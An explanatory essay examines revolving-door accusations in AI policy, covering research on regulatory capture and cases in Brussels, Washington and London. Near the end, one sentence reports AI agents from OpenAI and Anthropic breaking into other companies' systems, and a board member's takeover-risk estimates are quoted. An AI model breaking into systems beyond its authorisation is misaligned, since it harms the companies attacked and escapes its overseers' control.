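# Revolving-door accusations in AI policy: Brussels, Washington and London

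## What is a revolving door, and how could it change policy?

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between public office and the companies, lobbies or think tanks with a stake in government decisions. Political scientists were testing its effects at the US Federal Communications Commission as early as 1979. It has become a common accusation in AI policy. Watchdog groups in Brussels count the former EU officials who now lobby for technology companies, and in the United States the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) does something similar for the Biden administration. Critics also object to policy fellows, who work in government on fixed-term placements, when an outside funder pays them. They argue that such moves bend AI rules towards the interests of companies or funders. Defenders answer that a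 government cannot oversee AI without people who have worked on it.

The English term "revolving door" covers moves both into and out of government. German speakers call the practice *Drehtür*, the literal translation, or *Seitenwechsel*, a change of sides. The French word *pantouflage* comes from *pantoufle*, a slipper, and at first meant only leaving state service for private business. In Japan, *amakudari*, "descent from heaven", refers to officials retiring into companies, nonprofits and public bodies. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (Incerti, 2025) studies the Japanese system in detail.

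Clara Weiss, an invented official, drafts a ministry's safety-testing rules for the most capable AI models. In the simplest case, she leaves for a frontier lab, a company that develops such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The worry is that the prospect of that job influenced her work in office, and that she will use her government contacts to help the lab. If she spent ten years at the lab before joining the ministry, the worry is that she is still loyal to it. If she goes from lab to ministry and back, both worries apply, and her colleagues on each side know that she may return.

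Suppose Weiss joins the lab and calls her old colleagues to argue for a weaker testing rule. That call is lobbying, and it would be even if the caller had never worked in government. If she instead joins the lab as an engineer and never speaks to the ministry again, she has gone through the revolving door without lobbying anyone.

A conflict of interest is a private tie that could influence, or reasonably be seen to influence, how someone does a public job. Weiss has one if she owns shares in the lab while she drafts the rules, even if owning them never affects what she writes.

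Regulatory capture is a much larger claim, that policy steadily serves a special interest, usually the regulated industry, at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By this definition, it isn't capture when a lab profits from a good rule or when a ministry writes a bad one without industry influence.

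People who agree that AI policy is at risk of capture can still want opposite remedies. In the classic economic theory of capture, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses that theory to argue against writing new laws for each new technology. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would obtain weak rules or none.

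### From a job move to a harmed public

The argument that leads from the revolving door to capture has four steps:

1. People move between government and organisations with a stake in its decisions.
2. They carry contacts, knowledge, loyalties or hopes of a future job with them.
3. Officials decide differently as a result.
4. The changed decisions harm the public.

Most accusations document the first step thoroughly, because job moves leave a public trace. The rest is harder.

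An official's contacts still matter after she leaves government. Weiss's former colleagues return her calls, so the lab's objections reach the ministry earlier than a charity's and perhaps get a more patient hearing. Her knowledge helps the lab even if she calls nobody. She knows which clause her team thought was weak and how the enforcement staff choose their cases, and the lab can use this knowledge to comply with the rules or to get round them.

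Officials can also favour a former employer out of loyalty, without acting in bad faith. An official who spent ten years working with a lab's engineers may find their complaints about cost reasonable and a campaigner's complaints naive. Wei and colleagues use the term "cultural capture" for effects like this, in which policymakers lean towards the views of people they know, identify with or look up to.

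The hope of a future job can influence officials before any of them change jobs. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) reasons that agency staff pursue their own benefit rather than a distant and diffuse public interest, and that the regulated industry is better organised than the public and better able to reward staff. On this account, the lab can influence Weiss without making her an offer, as long as she knows that it hires people like her and might not hire someone who had caused it trouble.

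*Foot Out the Door*, a study of why bureaucrats leave for lobbying careers, describes the worst version of the accusation, in which industry's agents enter government and shape policy against the public interest, while other officials do the same in the hope of lucrative jobs. The study notes considerable debate about whether this happens, although it is undisputed that large numbers of people move between government and industry.

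The usual legal remedy is a cooling-off period, a time after leaving office during which a former official may not take certain jobs or lobby former colleagues. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients for one year. He could still advise them behind the scenes, as the watchdog Project On Government Oversight pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*. A similar rule would prevent Weiss's telephone call for a year, but she could still tell a new colleague whom to call and what to say. The rule also would not address loyalties that an official brings in from industry.

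### The case for the door

The hope of a private job could also make officials tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) compares two hypotheses. Under the rent-seeking hypothesis, employers hire former officials for their influence over old colleagues, so an ambitious official has reason to go easy on the industry. Under the human capital hypothesis, employers hire for expertise, so the same official has reason to build and demonstrate it through demanding work. If labs want someone who understands model testing thoroughly, Weiss could best impress them with a rigorous testing regime. The effect therefore depends largely on why the company is hiring, which outsiders can seldom see.

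A second defence of the revolving door is that it helps the state recruit skilled people. DeHaan and colleagues observe that the SEC needs people who know the industry. An agency that closed the door would probably have to pay more or accept weaker recruits. Incerti treats later private jobs as a kind of deferred pay, which helps ministries recruit people they cannot pay at market rates. Wei and colleagues also accept that some industry participation is desirable, and that technical expertise matters particularly in AI.

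A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical knowledge in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Defenders of the revolving door will take this to mean that expertise helps government avoid mistakes, while critics will take it to mean that engineers bring industry's assumptions with them. Without an agreed view of good regulation, the remark is consistent with both readings.

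### Testing the argument outside AI

The cleanest evidence on the value of contacts comes from the US Senate. In *Revolving door lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied what happened to lobbyists who had once worked for a senator when that senator left office. The departure cost these lobbyists a contact without changing what they knew about legislation. The revenue they brought in fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior.

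Clients therefore pay for access, which supports the second step of the argument. It doesn't show that access changes policy, since a client can pay handsomely for a meeting that changes nobody's vote. About three-quarters of the revenue also remains, some of which may be payment for knowledge. AI companies might have a different balance of motives. Few people have written testing rules for advanced models, and a lab could value Weiss's understanding of those rules more than her contacts.

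In the SEC study, which deals more directly with official decisions, deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. When the data ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive.

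In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger sums than their colleagues. The groups did not differ in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, where the temptation to go easy should be greatest. They had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of SEC specialisation, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. A smaller dataset on lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms showed no systematic difference in either direction.

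This is good evidence for the human capital hypothesis, with exceptions. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers bound for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they joined firms with many SEC alumni. The larger limitation is that the study covers only what happens after the SEC files charges, so it misses the most valuable favour a regulator can do for a company, which is never to file them. Michael Smallberg of POGO accepted the findings but doubted, in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that any single study could track all the ways the revolving door might affect the agency.

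I would expect the result to carry over to AI only in part.

Trial lawyers win or lose cases in public, so prospective employers can see how skilled they are. Much of the dispute over AI is about writing rules, which the study did not examine, and a lab cannot easily tell from a finished rule which official made it strict.

The best evidence that government decisions shift when companies hire former officials comes from Japan. Incerti collected the first job that each retiring civil servant reported between 2009 and 2019, about 12,400 moves, split almost evenly between for-profit firms and nonprofit or public bodies. He then compared companies that hired a former official with similar companies that had not. Government loans to the hiring companies rose by roughly 3 billion yen relative to the others by the second and third years, and returned to their earlier level by the fifth. Hires from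 the finance and economy ministries drove the increase, and hires from other ministries made no visible difference. The loan result is somewhat fragile. When Incerti required the companies to be similar for two years before the hire instead of one, the overall estimate was no longer statistically significant, although the effect for the two economic ministries remained in the year of the hire.

Investors seem to expect a benefit too. In a study of 47 newspaper announcements of senior appointments, share prices rose by about 2.2% on the day of the announcement if the official was taking an internal post, such as adviser or executive, but barely moved if the official was becoming a board director.

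Nonprofits with former officials as directors received negotiated contracts worth around 50 million yen more, but the effect was absent for officials who had come straight from a ministry. Japanese law bars officials for two years from joining organisations they directly oversaw, and Incerti suggests that some wait out the two years and then use their connections. If so, the cooling-off period delays their influence but doesn't prevent it.

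This evidence supports the contacts mechanism as far as the third step but leaves the fourth open. Incerti does not settle whether the waste outweighs the gains in recruitment, and cites Barbosa and Straub (2020), who found that Brazilian medical suppliers that hired former officials charged the government lower prices. Japan is also an unusual case because its officials are mostly generalists who seldom return to government, and Incerti's interviewees valued them for their connections rather than any technical skill. AI specialists may move several times, and companies want them partly for what they know. The study also did not test regulatory decisions. A ministry can direct a loan to one company, whereas a testing rule binds many companies and involves many people in the decision.

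### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to study industry influence on AI policy specifically. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews about American policy on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks. The interviewees included a serving and a former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten people from civil society in the United States, the EU and the UK. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most, and six came up most often.

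| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem and the options | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies press their case with policymakers directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers defer to prestige or technical reputation | 7 |
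| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or their outlets | 7 |

The revolving door is not among the six channels, and the interviewees disagreed about it. Some described it as pervasive in Congress, while others thought it was not yet a major issue. Several expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible experts outside the industry. The ranking may understate the revolving door's importance because the channels overlap. If Weiss lobbies her old ministry for the lab, for example, an interviewee could reasonably count that as advocacy.

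These numbers measure what informed people worry about. The researchers did not choose their interviewees at random, and 15 mentions of agenda-setting do not show how often it works or which decisions it changed. The interviewees also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so it is hard to establish that a policy goes against the public interest. Most of them did not believe that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding from their work that it was.

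*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal AI consultations and proposed rules. After adjusting for length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. One theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, but the paper finds little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the information. The study directly measures what was submitted through one channel of influence, but it does not measure the effect on policy or follow anyone's career.

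A broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 249 instances of what it classes as capture mechanisms. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* says these mechanisms include the revolving door, with former policymakers going on to advise or work for major AI companies. A catalogue of instances can establish that a practice occurs, but to show that it changed a rule, a researcher would need something like Weiss's drafts from before and after the lab took an interest in her, and the drafts of a similar official whom no lab wanted to hire.

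## What have watchdogs documented in Brussels?

Two campaign groups have produced much of the evidence on job moves between the EU institutions and technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The revolving door* gives their September 2022 count of former public officials who lobby for Google and Meta. The groups are nonprofits based in Brussels and Cologne, funded mostly by foundation grants and private donations, and they campaign against corporate influence on politics. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner Vranken argues that the EU should restrict lobbying by large technology companies, much as it did with tobacco. The groups' research is evidence from one side of the dispute, although much of it uses public records that anyone can check.

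Access passes are the most useful of these records. Lobbyists need one for regular entry to the European Parliament, and the EU's lobby register publishes the holders' names beside their employers' declared spending. LobbyFacts, a website that the two groups run, keeps old entries as well as current ones, so a researcher can see who has held a pass for which company since 2012 and then look up what each person did before. This method misses former officials who advise a company without visiting Parliament, and those who take jobs unrelated to lobbying.

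Companies in Germany's lobby register name their lobbyists and state whether each one recently held a post in government or parliament. The entry for Meta's German subsidiary lists eight lobbyists, two of whom had recently held such a post (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). One ran the office of the federal government's digital commissioner until January 2021, and the other advised a member of the Bundestag on digital policy until March 2025.

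### The 2022 count

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 79% of Google's lobbyists and 71% of Meta's had worked for a public body of the EU or a member state. The figures cover everyone who held a Parliament pass for either company at the time or earlier. In 13 cases, the person went from public office to lobbying for one of the companies within two years.

The percentages depend heavily on a broad definition. Two months in a public post were enough to qualify, internships counted, and the published figures do not distinguish trainees from heads of department. Suppose a company has had 20 pass holders and 15 qualify, or 75%. If six of those 15 were only ever interns, the share who had held a regular public job falls to 45%, and the share who had ever decided anything of interest to the company could be much smaller.

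Meta's figure also depends on a few people, since the company held two passes in 2012, ten at its peak in 2018 and around six after that. Many Brussels careers start with a traineeship in the institutions, so lobbyists for charities might also score highly on the same measure. Without comparing them with Google's and Meta's lobbyists, it is hard to say whether the two companies seek out former officials or simply hire from the local pool of candidates.

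The 13 quick moves are more significant, because these lobbyists' contacts in office were probably still recent. But the count is out of date. The groups downloaded their list of names on 8 September 2022, almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it doesn't cover OpenAI or the other young AI companies that have since opened offices in Brussels.

### Who gives permission

Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires officials who want to take a job within two years of leaving to tell the institution they worked for. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution may forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't reply within 30 working days, the job is considered approved. Senior officials also have a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not, in principle, lobby their former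 colleagues on matters they were responsible for. Separate rules cover commissioners and members of the European Parliament (MEPs).

The former employer thus decides whether its own official may take the new job. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the institutions give permission in more than 99% of cases, which the two groups take as a sign that the procedure is a formality. They may well be right, but the percentage alone can't establish it. Officials may not bother to request permission for a job that the institution would obviously refuse, and the figure includes any approvals that came with strict conditions. A better test would be how often the institutions impose conditions and whether anyone checks that people keep to them.

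The European Commission's approval of Aura Salla's move to Meta is harder to defend than the others. Salla held senior posts at the Commission between 2014 and 2020 and joined Meta within three months of leaving, while her request for approval was still pending. The Commission granted it a month later. She had worked on cybersecurity, disinformation and election interference, all sensitive subjects for a company that runs social networks.

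### Aura Salla and the Digital Omnibus

Salla was Meta's chief EU lobbyist from May 2020 to April 2023. In 2024 she won a seat in the European Parliament, where she sits with the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group. In February 2026 the EPP made her the industry committee's rapporteur on the data half of the Digital Omnibus, which means she drafts and negotiates the committee's position.

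The Digital Omnibus is the Commission's November 2025 package to amend EU digital laws. One proposal deals with the AI Act. The other, Salla's file, would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the ePrivacy Directive, which covers cookies and electronic communications. That proposal matters for AI because developers train models on large amounts of personal data.

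On 25 February, seven watchdog groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, asked the committee to withdraw the appointment. Transparency International EU published their letter as *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). The groups wrote that Salla had lobbied Parliament on privacy rules for Meta and that many people from the team she led at the company still lobby MEPs. As an MEP, she met Meta in September 2024 and January 2025. The groups added that Meta has an interest in the file because regulators had fined it seven times in five years for breaking the GDPR, for a total of €2.6 billion.

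The letter also raised her record on disclosure. She had owned undeclared shares in a defence company and sold them in April 2025, after the news site Follow the Money reported on them. The shares are unrelated to Meta, but her failure to declare them gives critics a reason to doubt that her declarations are complete.

The groups' more directly relevant complaint is that Salla failed to list her work at Meta as a potential conflict of interest in her newest declaration. Parliament's code of conduct requires a rapporteur to declare any such conflict. Salla's *Declaration on awareness of conflicts of interest* (2026), dated 12 February, does not mention the company. Members use the form to state whether they are aware of a conflict, so the answer depends on their own judgement of what counts. Three recent years as Meta's chief lobbyist would count as a conflict of interest in the sense used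 here, even if Salla has no loyalty left to the company.

Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2026) reported that Salla denied any bias and said she had filed her transparency declarations correctly. She told The Brussels Times that she wanted clear, workable rules that supported competitiveness while protecting people's rights.

The same article, The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules*, contains the most quoted defence of her appointment. Yvan Verougstraete, a Belgian centrist from outside her party and vice-chair of the industry committee, said that "poachers make the best gamekeepers". He too defended her on grounds of expertise, arguing that someone who knows the platforms' strategies from the inside can anticipate them. Sara Matthieu, a Belgian Green on the committee, called the appointment unacceptable because Meta had spent years fighting the rules that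 Salla would now negotiate.

Verougstraete's defence was conditional. He said the appointment called for extra vigilance and that everything would depend on Salla's choices, some of which are now public.

### What Salla did with the file

The Commission's most disputed idea was to narrow the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that, under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing patients' names with codes, keeps the key, and passes the records to an AI company. If the company had no realistic way to identify the patients, it could treat the records as outside the GDPR.

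Salla shares the work on Parliament's answer with the Estonian social democrat Marina Kaljurand. The industry and civil liberties committees are jointly responsible for the file, and Kaljurand is the civil liberties committee's rapporteur, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In June 2026, a draft from her committee deleted several of the Commission's proposed relaxations of the GDPR and strengthened protection against online tracking, according to Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026).

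Later that month the two committees published a joint draft. It largely kept the civil liberties committee's safeguards on data rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). On those points, the text Salla put her name to protects privacy better than the Commission's does, which counts against the fear that a former Meta lobbyist would simply write Meta's wishes into law. But the draft was a compromise, and the safeguards came from Kaljurand's side. Kaljurand also said in July that the reform should leave the definition of personal data alone, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026).

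The amendments that Salla tabled under her own name are better evidence of what she wanted. In October 2026 noyb, a privacy campaign group that Max Schrems chairs, graded more than 1,000 amendments by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy, as noyb's *Ranking* describes. An MEP's score is the number that strengthen it minus the number that weaken it. These are some of the results from GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, the website that noyb built for the purpose:

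| MEP or group | Weaken privacy | Strengthen privacy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Voss (EPP) | 76 | 9 | −67 |
| Angelika Niebler (EPP) | 58 | 2 | −56 |
| Aura Salla (EPP) | 43 | 8 | −35 |
| EPP as a whole | 248 | 24 | −224 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 89 | 25 | −64 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 25 | 37 | +12 |

Salla has the eighth-lowest score of any MEP, and the seven below her are all from her own group. She tabled about five amendments that weakened privacy for each one that strengthened it, while the EPP as a whole tabled about ten. Her amendments mostly went in the direction the watchdogs had predicted, but by this ratio they leaned somewhat less against privacy than her party's did.

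That makes it difficult to attribute them to Meta. An EPP rapporteur who had never worked in industry might well have tabled much the same list. Salla's opinions were also public. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* named her among the MEPs who favoured reopening the GDPR when the Commission's plans were known from a leaked draft. She may have formed those opinions at Meta, or they may have helped her get the job there.

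The ranking is also crude, because it gives a minor paperwork change the same weight as a new definition of personal data. It comes from a group that opposes most of the package, and it measures effects on privacy, which only roughly indicate what Meta gains. A small Finnish software firm could welcome many of the same amendments.

Comparing Salla's amendments with Meta's own requests would be a closer test, but the company's public statements are too general for that. In the German register, Meta says it wants targeted changes to the AI Act, the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive that clarify duties, cut administrative burdens and improve legal certainty. Almost anyone who supports the Omnibus could agree with that, and Salla describes her own priorities in similar terms. In their letter, the watchdogs cite an analysis in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that the Omnibus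 closely follows the demands of large technology companies. That analysis covered the Commission's proposal, which was published three months before Salla became rapporteur, so any industry influence on that text predates her role.

On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position of the member states' governments. They kept the existing definition of personal data. They would also let companies train AI on personal data without asking for consent if the company has a "legitimate interest" and people have a right to object, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council rejected the Commission's plan to let people set their cookie preferences once in the browser, which France and Germany had opposed. Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. It will then negotiate with the Council and the Commission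 in private meetings known as trilogues, where Salla's conduct will be harder to observe.

### Two cases from the AI Act

Cédric O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs before he became an adviser to Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in 2023. That summer Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put him in charge of its EU relations. The EU was then negotiating whether the AI Act should regulate foundation models, the general models behind products such as ChatGPT. O helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the act would damage Europe's competitiveness. France, with support from Germany and Italy, pushed to exempt these models from binding rules.

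Vranken writes that O, who was known to have influence with President Macron, played a key role in pushing the French government to this position. Of the Brussels cases, this one comes closest to showing a changed decision, because a former minister lobbied for a company and his old government took the company's side in a negotiation. Yet France had its own reason to protect the start-up, which it hoped would produce a European rival to ChatGPT. Germany also had a national AI company to consider, Aleph Alpha, which gave it a motive independent of O's lobbying. The three governments did not get everything they wanted, since the act that the EU adopted in 2024 places duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

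Jim Hagemann Snabe moved in the other direction, from industry into a public role, though without fully leaving industry. In 2026 the Commission chose Snabe, the chairman of Siemens' supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. The appointment came weeks after Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI half of the Omnibus on 7 May. Their deal delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and moved most AI in factory machinery out of the act and under separate machinery rules. Siemens had been among the companies that lobbied hardest for the rollback, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, objected that a company that had fought the rules would now decide how Europe integrates AI.

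Snabe's post is unpaid and advisory and ends on 31 March 2027, so "decide" overstates his role. His appointment also can't explain the deal, which came before it, and the German government had led the push for the machinery exemption. But Snabe has a plain conflict of interest, because he has a current tie to Siemens and advises on how European industry should adopt AI. The Commission replied that it had assessed his conflicts of interest thoroughly beforehand. He is suspending his roles at Google Cloud and the American AI company C3.ai for the length of his term, but the announced suspensions do not include Siemens. The Commission has not published its assessment, so outsiders can't tell how it dealt with that tie.

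### Meetings and money

Much of what the watchdogs found about the AI Act concerns lobbying rather than job moves. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, an investigation of the 2023 negotiations, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials that year. Industry and trade associations took part in 84 of them, civil society in 12 and academics in one. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The technology sector's declared lobbying budgets had grown from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million, and The Brussels Times gives a more recent figure of €151 million.

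The investigation also obtained documents through freedom of information requests. Meta had sent governments a 134-page table with its preferred wording beside the three institutions' versions of the act. Microsoft circulated a paper responding to a new proposal in the negotiations four days before the proposal became public.

These findings are good evidence of unequal access. In some ways they are stronger evidence than the career counts, because they concern a particular law at a particular time. But a company with a large budget and a famous product can get a meeting without hiring former officials. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google met European leaders that year as chief executives. Corporate Europe Observatory sorted the lobbyists who met MEPs by the kind of organisation they represented, so its figures do not show how many had worked for the EU.

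## Who has moved between AI companies and the US and UK governments?

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog in Washington, counted more than 100 former senior Biden administration officials who had taken jobs in the AI industry. OpenAI had hired the most, with 22, followed by Anthropic with 14 and Meta with nine, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

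The group's researchers ran targeted searches for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. This method can miss people without public profiles, so the true number is probably higher.

The list uses a broad definition of "AI industry" that includes chipmakers, defence companies, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta account for only 45 of the people on it. The first version, published on 3 August, had 98 names. A week later, the Revolving Door Project had expanded the list to more than 100 names and also widened one category to include other investment firms.

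It is hard to tell whether 100 is a lot. A president fills about 4,000 posts with political appointees, many of them junior, and the group did not count how many of Biden's appointees went to banks, law firms or universities. It also did not count Trump's officials in the same way, although it profiles his AI advisers in a separate series.

Some former US officials who joined AI companies now deal with the same part of government, or the same subject, as they did in office. Joel Meyer set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security and now runs Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior defence official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Two other OpenAI hires, Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, came from the office that handed out federal subsidies for chip factories.

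The Revolving Door Project argues that companies hire such people to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts from a future Democratic administration. It openly aims to persuade Democrats not to give these people senior posts again, especially in AI policy or procurement. The group accepts that Trump's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government, but says the private sector offers plenty of jobs outside AI and government relations.

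The newsletter discusses these hires alongside the companies' lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, excluding fees to outside firms. But the newsletter does not identify a rule or contract that a former Biden official changed. For now, its argument is mostly a prediction of harm after Democrats return to power.

Companies may also hire officials for reasons that have little to do with regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA as foreign spies target the labs. Someone who spent a career catching spies is useful to a lab even without contacts in government.

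### Hires from Trump's administrations

Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025 and helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI strategy. He joined OpenAI in July 2026, about eleven months after leaving the White House. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, presents the appointment as part of OpenAI's preparations for selling shares to the public.

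Dean Ball said he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, and work on the company's policy for advanced AI and its internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). He described the frontier lab as "a new kind of institution" that he wanted to help shape. Ball had often criticised the industry and the government, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the two sides would not always agree.

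OpenAI has pushed for federal law to override state AI laws, and the Action Plan also opposed burdensome state regulation. That overlap makes Ball's move look suspicious, but it could equally explain why he and the company got on. The eleven-month gap makes it less likely that he wrote the plan with this job in mind, but doesn't rule it out.

Chris Liddell, deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. Anthropic emphasised his experience of running large organisations, including as chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) noted that the company had been quarrelling with the White House over regulation since October 2025. Two weeks after the appointment, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

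### Investors in the White House

Trump's best-known AI advisers came from investment firms. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, co-wrote the Action Plan and oversaw a national policy framework published in March 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and more than 100 other AI companies. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) describes both men's careers critically.

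Sacks left the post in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the council's 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

Sacks served as a special government employee, a status for temporary advisers who may keep their outside business. The law limits them to 130 days of work in any 365, so someone who works two and a half days a week could serve indefinitely. The Revolving Door Project objects that Sacks stayed for well over 130 days, but only a record of the days he worked could show whether he exceeded the limit.

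Sacks's investments are a more serious problem. Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their finances unless they get a waiver, and the White House gave Sacks waivers to work on AI and cryptocurrency while he kept some holdings. A waiver makes such work legal, but the conflict of interest remains, even though Sacks plainly believed in light regulation regardless of his investments.

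According to the Revolving Door Project, Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an executive order that would have regulated frontier models. Trump later issued a version with softer requirements. This episode comes closer than any count of hires to showing influence on a decision, but it is weaker evidence about the revolving door. Zuckerberg had never held office and Trump already favoured light regulation, so access to the president seems to have mattered more than anyone's career history.

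After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, both Democrats and some of Trump's conservative allies, including Steve Bannon, blamed Trump's limited response on his links with the technology industry, The Jerusalem Post reported.

### Paul Christiano and the American institute

Paul Christiano's repeated moves complicate the usual revolving-door accusation. An AI safety researcher, he left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He then joined the body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, and gave up that role in 2024 to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. The institute, part of the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which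 oversees the business.

Christiano had left CAISI by then but remained a technical adviser at the Department of Commerce. He promised to stay out of government work related to OpenAI, including model evaluations, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). Federal conflict-of-interest law requires this, because it treats an organisation's financial interests as the official's own if he sits on its board. A recusal limited to OpenAI would still allow him to advise on tests of Anthropic's or Google's models, and the results would matter to OpenAI as a competitor.

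It isn't obvious which company Christiano's loyalties would favour. He has had formal roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and once shared a home with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. His knowledge is the more concrete worry, because he designed government tests for advanced models. OpenAI could use what he knows to make its models safer or to prepare them for the tests.

Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that no part of the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he thought he could help from the board's safety committee. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

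He has continued to speak out about AI risk since joining OpenAI's board. In November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%, and said of the labs' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These statements count against the idea that OpenAI gave him a seat to keep him quiet, though it is harder to see what he achieves in the boardroom.

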